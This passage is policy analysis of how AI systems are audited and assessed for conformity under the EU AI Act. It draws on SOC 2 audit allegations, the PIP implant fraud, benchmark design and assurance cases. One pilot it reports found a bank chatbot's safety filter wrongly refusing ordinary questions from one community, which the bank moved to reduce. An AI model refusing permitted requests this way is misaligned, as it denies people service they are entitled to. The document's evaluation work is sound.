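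A software supplier can also put pressure on an auditor, because it can send the auditor hundreds of clients. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that may threaten an auditor's independence, such as letting the supplier set the auditor's fee as part of a package, impose a fixed deadline, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. The AICPA's code may also prohibit an auditor from letting a supplier promise clients a "100% pass rate" on the auditor's behalf. DeepDelver says Delve's staff told the author's company that no client had ever failed an audit.

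A low price can also suggest that little was examined. DeepDelver reports a quote of less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, another common security credential. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on both, before any other costs.

KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* (2026) points out that when an auditor turns out not to be independent, the organisation under audit loses credibility too. In Delve's case, a client that handled patients' records could also have broken health privacy law while believing that it complied. But a client that clicked "accept" on board minutes it knew were invented is in a weaker position than a woman who trusted her surgeon and had no way to check the silicone in her implants.

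### An honest check and an invented one

An accurate automated check can also mislead people. Suppose software queries the hiring company's cloud service, which reports that all 40 of the company's databases are encrypted. This is good evidence that they are encrypted at that moment. A customer who concludes from the green tick that applicants' data are safe has inferred too much, because an employee with a valid password could still copy everything. The remedy is a clearer label and tests of other risks.

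A clearer label won't help if somebody enters "40 of 40 encrypted" without querying the cloud service. The reader needs a way to trace the result back to the system, such as a log from the cloud service that the hiring company can't edit. An unchecked result gets the same tick on a dashboard as a checked one, so an auditor should ask for the log even when the result is plausible.

PIP involved both problems. The company deceived TÜV about its materials, and many people probably took the CE mark to mean that an outside body had tested implants like theirs, when that body had mainly approved a system for making them. Honest records would have prevented the fraud, but the certificate would still have covered less than patients assumed.

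The allegations against Delve mostly concern invented evidence, but another of DeepDelver's examples is closer to over-reading. A client's description of its system claimed that the audit had covered all five SOC 2 subjects, while the report listed only security tests. A customer could notice the mismatch by comparing the claim with the list of tests, without knowing whether anyone had carried them out.

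### Checking an AI test report

The PIP case is an argument for more product testing. TÜV issued its certificate without testing the implants, and a laboratory test of a few taken from hospital stocks might have exposed the fraud years earlier. A quality management certificate under the AI Act, like the one TÜV issued, would not show that the product itself conforms.

AI software sold over the internet is in one way easier to sample than an implant, because an assessor could open an ordinary customer account with the hiring company and submit test CVs without warning. This could reveal whether the version on sale behaves like the one described in the technical documentation. Judging how the software ranks the CVs would still be harder than identifying the silicone in an implant.

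Schmitt's argument about invoices applies here too. If a provider reports that it sent 10,000 test applications to another company's language model, one at a time, the supplier's usage records should show about 10,000 requests. If the supplier billed for only 400, the provider would need to explain the difference. Like the silicone calculation, this check can show only whether the test could have taken place, not whether it was any good.

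The Delve allegations concern security audits, so even if they are all true, they are not evidence that anyone has fabricated AI benchmark results. Identical tests for every client, the AICPA's warning sign, suggest a careless SOC 2 auditor, but an AI benchmark is supposed to give every model the same questions. An official who compares several AI test reports should worry more about identical explanations of errors, or the same list of risks for a hiring tool and a waterworks agent.

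The accounting profession is now moving into this field. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced what they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. They describe it as an "assurance certification", although the AICPA has spent years explaining that a SOC 2 report isn't a certification. Buyers may well repeat the mistake they made with SOC 2 and treat the name as a guarantee.

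An assessor who suspects invented results can repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. If a provider ran 500 tests and falsely recorded a pass in 50 of them, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false pass. A different answer would not prove fraud, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The assessor would have to repeat the doubtful tests several times and compare the new answers with the original outputs, if the provider kept them.

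## Who should assess high-risk AI, and on what evidence

An assessor needs access to an AI system to repeat its provider's tests, and for most high-risk AI in the EU, no outside assessor will have that access before sale. Article 43 of the AI Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems and regulated products, but many EU states are late in setting up the authorities that appoint these assessors.

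### How missing standards change the procedure

The lack of harmonised standards affects some providers much more than others:

| Type of system | Who normally assesses it | If no standards or common specifications cover the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | The provider still assesses itself |
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | A notified body must assess it |
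| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product names | The manufacturer loses any option of avoiding an outside check by applying standards |

Under the text published by the European Commission, a notified body must also assess a biometric system if the provider has applied only part of a standard. The only standard apparently cited so far, EN 18286, covers quality management but not the requirements for the system itself. If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling emotion recognition software would therefore need a notified body, while the hiring company from the earlier sections could do its own assessment.

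This difference is hard to justify. Without a standard, a provider that assesses itself has no officially approved method to follow. That is a good reason to require an outside check, but it applies to hiring as much as to biometrics. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence about internal control will be scarce until the rules apply in December 2027.

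Providers of biometric systems can normally choose their notified body. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### Who can appoint a notified body

A notified body must be designated by a national notifying authority. EU states had until 2 August 2025 to set up this authority and another to supervise the market. By 17 June 2026 only nine had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another twelve had made some progress, and six had named neither. The European Commission had already cited delays in designating assessment bodies as one reason for its proposal to amend the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported concern that such delays could slow the approval of medical devices that use AI.

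The European Parliament and Council tried to speed up the designation of assessment bodies with the July 2026 amendment. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can submit a single application, if the law on medical devices provides for one. The authority that already handles designations under that law will process the application, unless the state chooses another. A state that is late in naming an AI authority may therefore still be able to designate some bodies.

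Notified bodies for regulated products can also start assessing high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if their existing designation included a check of certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, they can do these assessments without it for 18 months, a period that would end about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. This would help manufacturers that prepare early, but those that wait until August 2028 would need a body designated under the AI Act.

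The total number of notified bodies will be a poor guide to capacity, because each designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The amendment introduces codes for the type of product, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology, so a body designated only for AI in toys could not assess a face recognition system.

Another change applies to companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment and falls under the AI Office's supervision, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. The company still pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. This is an improvement on the arrangement that let PIP, the implant manufacturer, choose its own certifier, but it will cover only a small group of systems.

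Notified bodies and authorities have no settled position yet on how much weight to give a test suite, so a vendor cannot yet know whether its score will satisfy an assessor. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from applying the Act, explains that most of the formal evidence would have come from the high-risk duties. Because those duties were postponed, that evidence does not yet exist in mature form.

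### Provider, outsider or public benchmark

The Act's preamble defends self-assessment partly because product certifiers have little experience with the risks of AI outside regulated products, and it describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable at least for an initial phase. The provider also has the data, the code and the people who understand them. An authority can fine the provider later if it gets the assessment wrong. The threat of a fine works best when someone is likely to notice the fault, but a rejected job applicant usually can't see how the software ranked anyone else.

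The EU's data protection authorities took the opposite position in a 2021 joint opinion, arguing that high-risk AI should generally have an outside assessment before sale. An outside assessor has less reason to excuse a bad result. A notified body can also demand access that a customer or researcher would not get, although this helps only if the body uses that access, as the PIP case showed.

Outside testers can lack expertise too. In one of the *MARLA* pilots, a research institute tested the Italian start-up Covenance's AI agent, which helps companies assess data protection risks. The testers had no data protection specialists, so they had to assume which answers were correct. Covenance also had to pay to run its model during the tests, which limited how many could be run. If a notified body worked under the same conditions, a large company could pay for more test evidence than a small one.

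Another pilot suggests that assessments work best when outside researchers and an organisation's own staff do them together. Buscemi and colleagues tested a chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. The researchers and the bank began with seven groups of personal characteristics, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven. The bank's customer service team then wrote more than a hundred test situations in English, French and German, based on what clients ask.

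The thousands of test runs showed no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a question from a member of one community as inappropriate and accepted a similar question from a member of another. The bank decided to reduce these wrongful refusals. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers would have marked every refusal as safe.

Shared benchmarks are a third option. They address the problem that vendors can change the questions or scoring in their own tests to suit customers. AILuminate, released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on public prompts, but the official grade is based on hidden ones. Grades run from "poor" to "excellent" and depend largely on a comparison with reference models.

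This makes it harder to train a model on the answers, and customers can compare products from different companies. But a grade relative to other models doesn't show whether a model meets the legal requirements, because all the models could be too dangerous for a particular use, or all could be safe enough. ISO and IEC are working on common methods for testing text-generating AI, which could make such results easier to compare.

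In *MARLA*, Buscemi and colleagues expect much of conformity assessment to depend on expert judgement, because there are many measures of bias, robustness and accuracy but no agreed thresholds. They recommend recording how assessors reach their decisions, so that later standards can draw on them. Such records would be useful even under internal control. For example, if ten makers of hiring software had to explain why they accepted a given error rate, an authority could at least identify the weakest explanation.

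### Thirteen tests among 66 checks

The earlier mapping in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) covers far more of the Act than a test suite can. It divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks. Each check is either a test, which measures how the system behaves, or a control, which concerns documents, procedures and safeguards. Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. Five of the seven checks for Article 15 are tests, but all those for human oversight and quality management are controls. These counts don't measure how important each check is or how much work it takes. Thoroughly testing a system's defences against attack may take weeks, while checking that a policy exists may take minutes.

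The authors applied the mapping to software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles, in a project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Their entries for Article 15 were:

| Check | Type | Entry for the Scania software |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Early models faced heavy simulated network traffic |
| Detecting changes in the data | Test | An instruction to monitor traffic for changes |
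| Causing faults deliberately | Test | None |
| Backup components | Control | An instruction to provide a simpler fallback |
| Red teaming | Test | The system faced artificial attacks |
| Handing over to a person | Control | Uncertain detections trigger an alert for a person to verify |
| Calibration | Test | Performance figures include confidence intervals |

Automated tests can only partly show whether a person would take over when a system fails. Article 15 requires robustness, which a provider can achieve partly through backup or fail-safe plans. The mapping turns this into a requirement for "fallback and fail-safe", then into a check that the system can transfer control to a person if it fails. An assessor could feed the Scania software ambiguous traffic and see whether the alert appears. But the assessor would need the staff rota, the instructions and the records of earlier alerts to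 find out whether anyone would respond at three in the morning.

Some tests in the mapping are partly document reviews. For red teaming under the mapping, the assessor checks whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing. The assessor should also ask for the results and the limit the provider set beforehand.

The Scania table mixes finished work with plans and gives no test scores. Its entry for the calibration check is a confidence interval, which doesn't match the check. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an overall result, such as the share of attacks detected, whereas calibration concerns the software's confidence in each answer. An assessor who only checked that every row had an entry would miss the mismatch.

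The choice of example also raises a legal problem. The paper treats the software as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 of the Act do not directly apply to products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, because of where the Act's annexes list those laws. The requirements would apply to a truck mainly through future changes to vehicle law. The mapping can still help Scania organise its evidence, and the paper presents it as a reference that others should adapt, not as a definitive reading of the Act.

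### An art installation that reads faces

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt an AI system and improved it until it passed an assessment. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The system classifies faces as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. It came from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to the viewer's expression, captured by a camera.

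The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Autischer and colleagues examined only reliability and fairness. They had rated the risk in some of the other dimensions just as high, but did not have time to assess them.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
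| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the four emotions:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is highest when each of the four emotions gets 25 per cent, which gives ln 4, or about 1.386. The original model's entropy was 1.38, almost the maximum. Its first choice was right more than half the time, but it barely preferred that choice to the others. The accuracy figure in the documentation did not show this, and the researchers found it only when they tested the model. This is a good argument against assessing documents alone.

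Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence as an improvement, but the improved model may now be overconfident. If both figures are averages over all the test images, its average confidence is about 79 per cent and its accuracy is 68 per cent, so its confidence is about ten percentage points too high. The original model's confidence was much too low. A calibration test like the one in Buscemi and colleagues' mapping would check for this kind of mismatch. The two models' accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers added a third collection of images and changed the mix of emotions between versions.

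The researchers assessed fairness by using software to estimate the sex, race and age of the people in the images. Accuracy was 69.78 per cent for women and 66.22 per cent for men. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. The paper calls both gaps acceptable, but does not derive that limit from the Act.

The system's accuracy was 45.61 per cent for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. The reliability target was at least 60 per cent, which the system met overall but missed by more than 14 percentage points for the older group. The researchers could not find more training images of older faces, and older people were not the installation's main audience. They noted that the problem would have to be solved before the system was put to other uses. Yet they concluded that the system met the fairness criteria and that the gaps were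 acceptable in all the categories they tested.

According to the paper, this was not a conformity assessment. Fraunhofer completed its catalogue before the Act was final, and the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's procedures. The provider would still need a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring after sale. It would also have to check that nobody intended to use the software for a banned purpose, such as reading employees' emotions at work.

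Article 43 adds another obstacle because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category. While the standards are missing, a provider would need a notified body to assess its system, even if it had answered every question in the catalogue. The body could still do this without the standards, because the provider could demonstrate compliance by other means.

The exercise was still worthwhile because it showed the researchers that they had no information about the people in their training images, and led them to test the system with simulated headscarves, poor lighting and blur. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, propose using the same catalogue for job-matching software and likewise warn that it does not lead to an EU declaration of conformity.

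### A benchmark score in an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasoning from test results to what they prove, which a test report leaves the reader to work out. It starts with a claim about a system, divides the claim into smaller ones, and links each to evidence and to the assumptions behind it. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used assurance cases for safety, and usually call them safety cases.

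Suppose the hiring company claims that its software does not put women at a material disadvantage when hospitals use it to shortlist nurses. Part of an invented case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The language model rarely relies on gender stereotypes | 96 per cent on a public bias benchmark | The model may have seen the questions in training |
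| The complete software treats equivalent applicants alike | In 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in gendered words, the decision changed in 8 | None of the CVs includes a career break |
| Recruiters correct poor rankings | They changed 6 of 400 shortlists | They may simply have accepted the other 394 |
| The company will notice later problems | A named manager compares selection rates each month | Many applicants do not state their sex |

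The benchmark score supports only the first row. To use it for the main claim, the company would have to argue that a model that answers short questions without stereotypes also ranks nurses fairly. The paired CVs test the fairness of the ranking more directly. For software that extracts skills from interviews, Forster and colleagues similarly propose swapping the gendered expressions in a transcript and checking whether the result changes.

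If the decision had changed in 300 pairs instead of 8, the case would fail despite the benchmark score of 96 per cent. In a test suite that averages its results, a score that high could make up for the failures. The company can also use the objections to decide what to do next. Women may be more likely than men to have taken time off to care for children, so the company should add pairs in which one applicant has a two-year career break. That would strengthen the case much more than raising the benchmark score to 99 per cent.

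The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but the technical documentation must demonstrate compliance, and an assurance case is a sensible way to organise it. An assessor could then question a particular step in the argument instead of searching hundreds of pages for the reasoning.

However, the company writing the case has an interest in its conclusion and may leave out awkward evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Someone outside the team should therefore try to prove the case wrong and have the authority to order more tests.

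### Legal protection for assessed companies in the United States

Some US lawmakers have offered companies a legal defence in return for good practice. Texas adopted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, with effect from January 2026. The law bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

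As adopted, the Texas law gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation by certain methods. One is testing, including red teaming. Another is an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework. If a company's tests find nothing and somebody else discovers the violation, a high score does not qualify it for the defence. This gives companies a reason to choose difficult tests, whereas requiring a pass mark encourages them to choose easy ones.

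Other proposals would rely on private verifiers. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries caused by their models. The bill did not become law that year. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar approach under the name "independent verification organisations".

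Supporters argue that specialised verifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, and that developers would volunteer for verification in return for legal protection. Much depends on who chooses the verifier and what happens if it is careless. Elisabeth Schmitt could at least sue TÜV Rheinland without facing a defence based on TÜV's own certificate. Under a law like the California proposal, a lenient certificate could help a developer defeat an injured person's claim, so the state would need the power to inspect verifiers' work and revoke their approval.
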